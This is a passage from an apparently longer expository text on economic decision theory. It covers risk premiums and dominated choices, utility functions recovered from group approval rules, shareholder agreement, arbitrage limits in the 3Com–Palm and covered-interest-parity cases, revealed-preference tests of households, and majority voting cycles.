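Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that this can happen to almost anyone who makes each decision separately. Unless the person has constant absolute risk aversion, some pair of independent choices, each between two options, leads them to a dominated total. The theorem assumes that the person can compare any two gambles, prefers more money to less, and values each gamble the same as some certain amount.

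The proof uses the risk premium, which is how much of a gamble's average payoff a person would give up to avoid the risk. Suppose a manager faces an equal chance of $0 or $1,000 and would give up $50 to avoid the uncertainty. If every payoff were $10,000 higher, the manager would give up only $30. Now offer the manager two choices:

- $455 for certain, or an equal chance of $0 or $1,000,
- $10,465 for certain, or an equal chance of $10,000 or $11,000.

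In the first choice, the manager takes the certain amount, giving up $45 on average. In the second, the manager takes the gamble because avoiding it would cost $35. The total is equally likely to be $10,455 or $11,455. The opposite choices would add $10 to each outcome, making the total $10,465 or $11,465. A similar pair of choices exists whenever a person's risk premium changes as the payoffs rise or fall together.

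Constant absolute risk aversion means that the premium never changes in this way. Among expected-utility maximisers, it requires either risk neutrality or an exponential utility function (curved the opposite way for someone who likes risk). With an exponential function, adding a fixed amount c to every payoff x gives

E[−e^(−(x+c)/ρ)] = e^(−c/ρ) · E[−e^(−x/ρ)].

The extra factor is the same for every gamble, so it cannot change their ranking. Adding an independent gamble also contributes only a common factor, so this person can decide on each gamble separately and would gain nothing by grouping them. Someone with an exponential utility function who refused one of Thaler's projects would therefore refuse all 25 as a package.

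For a firm to share this protection, all its departments need the same risk tolerance. If one department would pay $50 to avoid a gamble and another would pay only $30, the firm can lose money just as the manager did, even if neither premium ever changes. This is a good reason to set one risk tolerance for the whole firm.

A firm whose departments share the same risk tolerance can still give up a sure gain if their gambles are connected. Suppose one department holds a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and another holds a ticket that pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. If both have exponential utility functions and a risk tolerance of $250, each values its ticket at about $45 and will sell it for $46. The firm then receives $92 for two tickets that were certain to pay $100 between them. Risk-neutral departments would each have asked for at least $50. Rabin and Weizsäcker note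 that anyone who decides separately on connected gambles and is not risk-neutral can make this kind of mistake.

The theorem proves that damaging pairs of choices exist, but it doesn't prove that firms often face them. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated how much a single pair could cost by fitting a utility function to the answers in their American survey. A person with that function could lose about $183 on one pair of choices with stakes of up to $2,500. A firm makes many more than two decisions, but its finance department may catch some of the mistakes.

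### Recovering a utility function from an approval rule

An observer may be able to work out a utility function for a firm that has never written one down. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, show how to do this from the members' utility functions and the rule by which they approve projects. Let uᵢ(x) be member i's utility from a project with outcome x. Members try to approve projects with a utility above zero, but they make random errors. The method has three steps:

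1. Convert each member's utility into a probability of approval, sᵢ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−uᵢ(x))).
2. Combine the probabilities. If everyone must approve, multiply them together. If one approval is enough, multiply the members' probabilities of rejection and subtract the result from 1.
3. Find the utility that would give a single person the same probability of approval, s(x), as the firm: U(x) = ln[s(x)/(1 − s(x))].

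For example, if two members are each 50 per cent likely to approve a project, a firm that requires unanimity approves it 25 per cent of the time, and its utility is −1.1. If the firm needs only one approval, it approves the project 75 per cent of the time, and its utility is +1.1.

With two members, A and B, the formulas are

unanimity: U = −ln(e^(−u_A) + e^(−u_B) + e^(−u_A−u_B)),

one approval: U = ln(e^(u_A) + e^(u_B) + e^(u_A+u_B)).

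The largest term in the brackets usually matters most. Under unanimity, the firm's utility is therefore close to the lower of the two members' utilities, or to their sum if both are negative. If one approval is enough, it is close to the higher of the two, or to their sum if both are positive. Neither rule produces the average that earlier marketing research had assumed for groups such as families. Larger groups are more cautious under unanimity and more adventurous when one approval is enough.

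The method can also describe groups whose members want opposite things. Csaszar and Eklund imagine an academic department in which one faction prefers to hire theorists and the other prefers empirical researchers. If both factions must approve a hire, the department favours candidates in the middle but accepts even the most suitable candidate only about 20 per cent of the time. An outsider might mistake the members' disagreement about what they want for high standards.

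Csaszar and Eklund next use the recovered functions to evaluate a bet that pays 10 or loses 10. A's utility is 5 + x and B's is −5 + 3x. If both must approve, the firm's utility is about 15 for a win and −40 for a loss, so it should accept only if the chance of winning is at least 40/55, or 73 per cent. If only one must approve, the utilities are about 40 and −5, and an 11 per cent chance is enough.

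These predictions may fail if the members know the odds and judge the bet for themselves. A's expected utility is positive if the chance of winning is above 25 per cent, and B's if it is above 58 per cent. If the chance is 65 per cent, A's expected utility is 8 and B's is 4, so the probability that both approve is about 98 per cent. The recovered function gives the bet a utility of −4.25, which implies only a 1.4 per cent probability of approval.

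The difference arises because the function describes how the firm responds to each outcome separately. It uses A's utility for a win, because A is less enthusiastic than B, but adds both members' dislike of a loss. Neither member weighs the bet this way, so an analyst who used the function to advise the firm would tell it to turn down bets that both members want. If one member's approval is enough, the analyst would tell the firm to accept bets with a chance of winning between 11 and 25 per cent, which neither member wants. The recovered function can conflict with every member's preferences, as Jerison's representative consumer could.

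The function is more useful for predicting how often a firm will approve projects whose outcomes its members can judge directly. Even then, it changes if the firm replaces a member or adopts a different rule, or if members stop making independent errors. For example, two undecided members who rely on the same forecast might always agree, and a firm that requires unanimity would then approve half of the projects instead of a quarter. Csaszar and Eklund leave learning and other changes over time to later work, and suggest testing the method in the laboratory by measuring the utility functions of members and their groups.

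### When shareholders agree

Shareholders with very different tastes would all want a firm to maximise its market value if markets were competitive and complete, meaning that people could trade income for every possible circumstance. Suppose investors would pay $110 million for the profits from one business plan and $100 million for those from another. A shareholder who owns 1 per cent of the firm and prefers the second plan's profits, perhaps because they are higher in a recession, would still be better off if the firm adopted the first. They could sell their share of its profits for $1.1 million, spend $1 million on claims that pay the same as 1 per cent of the second plan's profits, and keep $100,000.

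Real markets do not cover every risk, so shareholders may disagree. Unlike the members of a syndicate, they cannot divide each gamble as they like, because each share receives the same payment. In Smith's example, three people each own a third of a firm that has an equal chance of making $5 million or nothing. For the first shareholder, the gamble is as good as a certain $1.99 million for the firm. For the others, the figures are $2.20 million and $2.18 million. If someone offered the firm a certain $2.1 million instead, only the first shareholder would want to accept.

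Trading shares can almost remove this disagreement, but it does not make market value a reliable objective. After the three trade, each would regard the gamble as worth about $2.15 million to the firm, but its market price would be only $1.80 million. The price reflects what investors would pay for one more share, and each extra share adds more risk than the one before. A firm that maximised market value would therefore choose a certain $2 million, even though all three shareholders would prefer the gamble.

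Shareholders may also care about more than money. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should maximise their shareholders' welfare, which may differ from market value. Suppose a factory could prevent some pollution for $1 million, but cleaning it up later would cost $5 million. The $1 million the factory saves by polluting would not pay for the cleanup, so shareholders who care about the damage may prefer the factory to prevent it, while those who care only about their returns will not. Hart and Zingales suggest letting shareholders vote on such policies.

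When shareholders do vote, they usually seem to agree. Crès and Tvede (2016), in *Why so much consensus?*, examined 794 decisions at the 2014 annual meetings of France's 40 largest listed companies and found average support of 94.9 per cent. Even proposals on the pay of individual managers and directors averaged 89.2 per cent. They find this agreement puzzling because markets are incomplete and some of these companies affect one another's profits. They suggest that shareholders and companies influence each other's views until they agree.

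Another possibility is that shareholders defer to the board. Crès and Tvede left out six proposals that boards had opposed, and none of these won more than 16 per cent of the vote. Such results may reflect shareholders' trust in directors more than shared goals for the company.

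## Public records of prices, household spending and votes

Economists can study large groups through records of prices, purchases and ballots, even though they cannot rerun an election under different rules. Prices can show whether a group is open to a sure loss through arbitrage. Spending records can show whether a group's purchases fit a single utility function, and ranked ballots can show whether majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

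### 3Com and Palm

On 2 March 2000, the American network-equipment company 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm, its maker of handheld computers, to the public. It planned to give the remaining Palm shares to 3Com shareholders later that year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. If 3Com carried out the plan, one of its shares had to be worth at least 1.525 Palm shares, because the rest of 3Com could not be worth less than zero.

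Palm closed that day at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81, according to Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* The implied value of everything else 3Com owned was

81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −$63.16 a share,

or about −$22 billion in total. Yet 3Com had a profitable business and more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Newspapers explained the error the next day, but the implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days.

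A trader could in principle have profited by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and returning them later. A trader who bought 1,000 3Com shares and sold 1,525 borrowed Palm shares would have taken in about $63,000 more than they spent. Once 3Com handed over its Palm shares, the trader could have returned them to the lender and kept the money and a stake in the rest of 3Com.

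Palm shares were difficult to borrow because few were in circulation and many belonged to individuals whose brokers did not lend them. Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, found in one broker's records that lending fees were about 25 per cent a year from 10 April to 9 May and about 50 per cent after that. Option prices imply even higher costs. On 17 March, Palm shares cost $55.25, but a trader who used options to bet against them until November got the equivalent of only $39.12, 29 per cent less. When Lamont and Thaler valued Palm at option prices, the rest of 3Com was worth $1.56 a share instead of −$16.26.

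Borrowing shares was also risky. If Palm had risen to $120 while 3Com stayed the same, the trader would have lost another $38,000 on paper. The lender could have demanded more collateral or asked for the shares back, forcing the trader to close the position at a loss before 3Com completed its plan. Economists call such obstacles limits of arbitrage.

### Palm owners who had no need to borrow

Limits of arbitrage explain why outsiders did not correct the price, but not why anyone held Palm. The owner of 1,525 Palm shares could have sold them, bought 1,000 3Com shares and kept about $63,000. If the plan went ahead, the owner would have got 1,525 Palm shares back and still owned part of 3Com. Not every owner can have been earning lending fees, because whoever buys a borrowed share also has to hold it or lend it again. At the peak, investors held $2.5 billion of Palm shares that they were not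 lending, and they passed up a certain gain if the plan was certain to go ahead.

But the plan was not certain, because 3Com's board could cancel it and the company was waiting for a tax ruling. Cherkes and colleagues cite an earlier study of 84 cases in which a company seemed to be worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. In 30 per cent of them, the discrepancy never disappeared.

They argue that doubts about the plan could have made it rational to own Palm directly. On 21 March, Palm cost $48.38 and 3Com $64.11. If the rest of 3Com was worth $4 a share, buying Palm through 3Com cost about (64.11 − 4)/1.5 = $40.07, a discount of 17 per cent. An investor who saw a 30 per cent chance of cancellation would expect no gain from this discount if they thought cancellation would destroy at least 0.17/0.30, or 57 per cent, of the value of Palm shares held through 3Com. Managers might waste Palm's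 profits on other projects.

The same calculation works less well for the first day, when the discount was 45 per cent. A 30 per cent chance of cancellation would not have justified paying the higher price, even if cancellation would have made the Palm shares inside 3Com worthless. With a loss that large, the investor would still have needed to think cancellation at least 45 per cent likely. Buyers who hoped to resell within days may not have made this calculation.

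Lamont and Thaler searched for every sale like Palm's from 1996 to 2000 in which the parent company had announced that it would distribute its remaining shares. In six of the 18 they found, the implied value of the parent's other assets was clearly negative. All six were technology companies, and the period included an extraordinary boom in technology shares, so the proportion may be unusually high. However, the test detects an overpriced subsidiary only when the error exceeds the value of everything else the parent owns, so it would miss a large error in the price of a small subsidiary.

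### Borrowing dollars to lend yen

Currency markets offer a better test, because they are very large and traders know when a contract will pay. Suppose a dollar loan costs 1 per cent a year and a yen deposit pays nothing. A trader borrows $100 million, changes it into yen and deposits the yen for a year. The trader also signs a forward contract, which fixes in advance the rate for changing the yen back into dollars. If the contract returns $101.25 million, the trader can repay $101 million and keep $250,000.

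Covered interest parity is the condition that no such profit exists. Economists measure departures from it by the cross-currency basis,

basis = dollar interest rate − (foreign interest rate − forward premium),

where the term in brackets is the dollar return from lending abroad with a forward contract. In the example, the basis is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 percentage points, or −25 basis points.

Before 2007, the basis for major currencies was close to zero. Du, Tepper and Verdelhan (2018), in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, found that its average size across ten currencies was 24 basis points from 2010 to 2016, for three-month loans between banks. One possible reason was that banks lending in some currencies faced a greater risk of default. To rule this out, they also examined one-week loans secured by safe collateral. The table gives the results from 2009 to 2016, after the trading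 costs they could measure:

| Currency | Average profit when positive, in basis points a year | Share of the period with a profit |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss franc | 15.6 | 83% |
| Danish krone | 18.5 | 70% |
| Euro | 11.2 | 80% |
| Japanese yen | 17.1 | 93% |

The yen profit comes to about $3,300 a week on $100 million. It is small, but it recurred for years in one of the world's largest markets. The test can detect very small gaps because traders quote both interest rates and exchange rates precisely.

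### Whether a gain that needs capital is certain

Du and colleagues trace the gaps partly to rules that limit how much banks can borrow. Banks report their assets at the end of each quarter. The one-week gap widened one week before a quarter ended, when a one-week contract would first appear in the report, and the one-month gap widened one month before. The three-month gap showed no such pattern, because a three-month contract always crosses a reporting date.

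Suppose the rules require $3 of shareholders' money for every $100 of assets, however safe. The yen trade then ties up $3 million. If the bank could earn 10 per cent on that money elsewhere, it would give up $300,000 to make $250,000. The trade is therefore not a certain gain for this bank, because shareholders' money is scarce.

The answer may be different for the market as a whole. Shareholders could supply another $3 million for this trade alone and earn more than 8 per cent on it at almost no risk. They would have less reason to do so if raising the money were expensive, or if much of the benefit went to the bank's lenders, whose loans would become safer. Shareholders and lenders might still gain by agreeing to share the profit. If they could reach such an agreement cheaply and have not, the market is missing a gain even though no trader is making a mistake.

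According to *Global FX markets when hedging takes centre stage* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, the basis narrowed as interest rates rose in 2022 and 2023, because protection against changes in the dollar had become expensive and investors bought less of it. Japanese life insurers, for example, cut the protected share of their foreign holdings from about 60 to 40 per cent. Borner and Sorg (2026), in *CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve*, still find persistent gaps between the dollar and the Swiss franc, but weaker distortions around reporting dates since 2022.

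The size and direction of the gap now depend on which interest rates one compares. Du, Keerati and Schreger (2025), in *Decoupling Dollar and Treasury Privilege*, find that the usual gap remains for bank rates but has reversed for government bonds. In the 2020s, the two ten-year gaps have had opposite signs, with one measuring up to about 30 basis points and the other roughly 25 to 40, according to the summary in NBER's *Convenience Yields*.

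Shin (2026), in *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, examined government-bond gaps from 2008 to June 2025. Three public indicators accounted for about 64 per cent of their variation over time: general financial conditions, the strength of the dollar, and the difference between long and short American interest rates. One would expect this if the gaps depend on how scarce funding is, although Shin does not claim to have identified the cause.

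### Options that every cautious investor should sell

Some prices offer a gain in expected utility but no riskless profit. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and next month will be at 85, 100 or 118, with equal chances, and interest is negligible. A call option that lets its owner buy the index at 109 will pay 9 in the best case and nothing otherwise. If the option sells for 4, an investor who owns the index can sell one and put the 4 into more of the index:

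| Index next month | Investor who only holds the index | Investor who also sells the option |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 104.0 |
| 118 | 118.0 | 113.7 |
| Average | 101.0 | 102.0 |

Selling the option raises the average and reduces the spread, so any risk-averse investor whose wealth is in the index should want to sell, whatever their utility function. This is second-order stochastic dominance, which is weaker than first-order dominance because it assumes risk aversion. Nobody can make a riskless profit at this price, because a seller would need at least 4.09 to cover the payout in all three cases.

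George Constantinides, Jens Jackwerth and Stylianos Perrakis used bounds of this kind in *Mispricing of S&P 500 Index Options* (2009). They examined one-month call options on the main American share index from 1986 to 2006 and found many prices outside the bounds, even after trading costs. If past returns were a good guide to the odds, investors were passing up trades that would have raised their expected utility. That condition matters less for 3Com or the yen, where the trader does not need to estimate how likely each price is.

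### Why national spending rarely fails the test

In 1982, the economist Hal Varian tested whether American consumption from 1947 to 1978 could have come from a single consumer. He used the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which extends the weak axiom to chains of purchases. If a consumer chose X when they could afford Y, and Y when they could afford Z, they must not choose Z when X would have cost less. A set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function that always rises with spending could have produced it. Varian found no violations in annual figures for nine categories of spending.

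This is weaker support for a representative consumer than it sounds, because economic growth makes the test easy to pass. Alice and Bob violated the weak axiom partly because their second basket of peppers and mushrooms would have cost $119 at the old prices, when they had $120. If both incomes had been 1 per cent higher on the second occasion, their second basket would have cost $120.19 at the old prices, which is more than they had. The violation would have disappeared, even though wealth would have moved between them in the same way.

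Economists can measure how demanding a test is by applying it to Becker's random shoppers, as Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. Suppose a random shopper has the pair's two budgets, $120 at the old prices and $135 at the new ones. The table gives the chance that the shopper's choices violate the weak axiom, and the chance if the second budget had been larger:

| Second budget | Chance of a violation |
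|---|---|
| $135 | 22% |
| $148.50 (10% larger) | 4% |
| $150 or more | 0% |

At $150, the shopper can no longer use up the second budget on a basket that would have left money over from the first. National incomes often grow enough each year to have the same effect, so a country can pass even if its people's choices follow no pattern.

Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that total demand need not resemble one consumer's. In *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, Chiappori and Ekeland (2011) conclude that economists generally need data on individuals to test theories about a group's members. For example, Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin found conditions that market prices must satisfy if every trader maximises utility, but checking them requires knowing what each trader owned at the start, and the theory may rule out nothing if only totals are known.

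### Couples who choose efficiently without one utility function

Smaller groups offer a more informative test. The collective model of the household assumes that two people reach an efficient decision. At prices p and total income y, they act as if they maximised

μ(p, y) · u₁ + [1 − μ(p, y)] · u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities and μ is the first person's weight. If μ never changes, the couple has a single utility function. But a price change may give one of them more influence, for example by raising their wage, and so may paying a benefit to one partner instead of the other.

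The prediction concerns how each purchase responds to each price. Suppose tea becomes slightly dearer and a household gets just enough extra income to afford its old basket. For a single utility maximiser, the effect on coffee purchases, per dollar of price rise, must equal the effect of an equally compensated rise in the price of coffee on tea purchases. Economists collect these responses in a Slutsky matrix, with entries

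Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ · ∂xᵢ/∂y,

where xᵢ is the amount of good i that the household buys. The matrix of a single maximiser is symmetric, so Sᵢⱼ = Sⱼᵢ.

A couple's matrix can also include the effect of a change in influence:

Sᵢⱼ = (symmetric part) + aᵢbⱼ.

Here bⱼ measures how much the price of good j shifts the weight towards the first person, and aᵢ measures how that shift changes purchases of good i. If giving Ann more weight means buying one more book and one less bottle of wine, every price change that shifts the weight must change purchases of books and wine in that same proportion.

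To test this, let Mᵢⱼ = Sᵢⱼ − Sⱼᵢ. The symmetric part cancels, leaving aᵢbⱼ − aⱼbᵢ. When a household buys five goods, its budget determines the responses for the fifth once the other four are known, and the theory requires

M₁₂M₃₄ − M₁₃M₂₄ + M₁₄M₂₃ = 0.

With four goods or fewer, any household meets the condition, so the test cannot detect anything.

Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori applied this theory to Canadian households in 1998. Single people's spending was consistent with a symmetric matrix. Couples' spending was not, but their responses did fit the collective model. Chiappori and Ekeland report the same pattern across this study and later ones by Dauphin, Fortin, Kapan and others. The result for single people matters because a badly chosen demand formula would probably have produced false rejections for them too.

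The tests are good evidence against a single utility function for couples but weaker evidence that couples are efficient. Valérie Lechene and Ian Preston studied couples in which each partner decides separately how much to spend on shared goods. If there is only one such good, these couples' responses can have the same structure as an efficient couple's, even though they may spend too little on it. The tests also concern what households buy, so they could miss waste in household production, such as the misallocated manure Udry reported on farms in Burkina Faso.

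Even an efficient couple may be missing an expected gain. Under the pooling contract described earlier, Alice and Bob fixed their weights before they knew prices. A couple with such an agreement would have a symmetric matrix. The rejection of symmetry therefore suggests that couples do not fully insure each other against price changes, although they may waste nothing once prices are known. Another explanation is that partners who already live with different prices started out with different weights.

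### How often majorities run in circles

A majority cycle leaves a group without a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a direct majority vote. If three voters ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6 per cent) would produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the figure would approach 8.8 per cent.

In *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox* (2014), Adrian Van Deemen collected 265 real elections and polls from 37 studies. Of these, 25 (9.4 per cent) had no Condorcet winner. This figure may be too high, because researchers are more likely to write about a vote with a cycle than one without.

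Complete sets of ranked ballots avoid much of this bias. A collection of 189 American ranked-choice elections from 2004 to 2022 contains one cycle, in a 2021 race for the Minneapolis city council. Cycles are more common in small groups, so committees may be more exposed to them than electorates are. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, analysed more than 10,000 non-political polls. About 17 per cent of those with at least 10 voters had no Condorcet winner, compared with about 1 per cent of those with at least 300.

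### Riker, Mackie and the votes that ballots leave out

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that cycles make the "will of the majority" an empty idea. If, whatever a government does, some majority would prefer another option, no policy can be what the people want. He concluded that elections should only give voters a way to remove officials. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie replied that cycles are rare in practice and cited laboratory committees that settled on stable outcomes.

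Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, objects that stable outcomes do not rule out a cycle in preferences, because members may stop proposing changes that a majority would still support. For instance, Fiorina and Plott's committees reached fairly predictable decisions even when no point could beat all the others. To exploit such a cycle as a money pump, someone would still have to call the votes and collect a fee.

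Election data also omit the decisions in which cycles should be most common. A ballot lists a few candidates, whereas a legislature choosing a budget has an almost unlimited number of options and, as in McKelvey's theorem, will rarely have a Condorcet winner. Ingham notes that Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of cycles in a large statistical study of electorates, but the study considered only short lists of options. Discussion has not been proven to eliminate cycles either. In one experiment it brought voters' preferences closer to a single line, but those voters already had a Condorcet winner before they talked.

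Majority voting can cycle without wasting anything. Suppose three people divide a dollar by majority vote. Two of them can split it equally, but the third can then offer one of them 60 cents and keep 40. Every division can lose to another, but each uses the whole dollar, so the group never passes up a gain that all three could share. Conversely, a group can miss a large gain even when there is a Condorcet winner. If 51 voters each gain $1 from a policy and 49 each lose $100, the policy beats the status quo, although all 100 would be better off if the losers paid each winner $2 to drop it.
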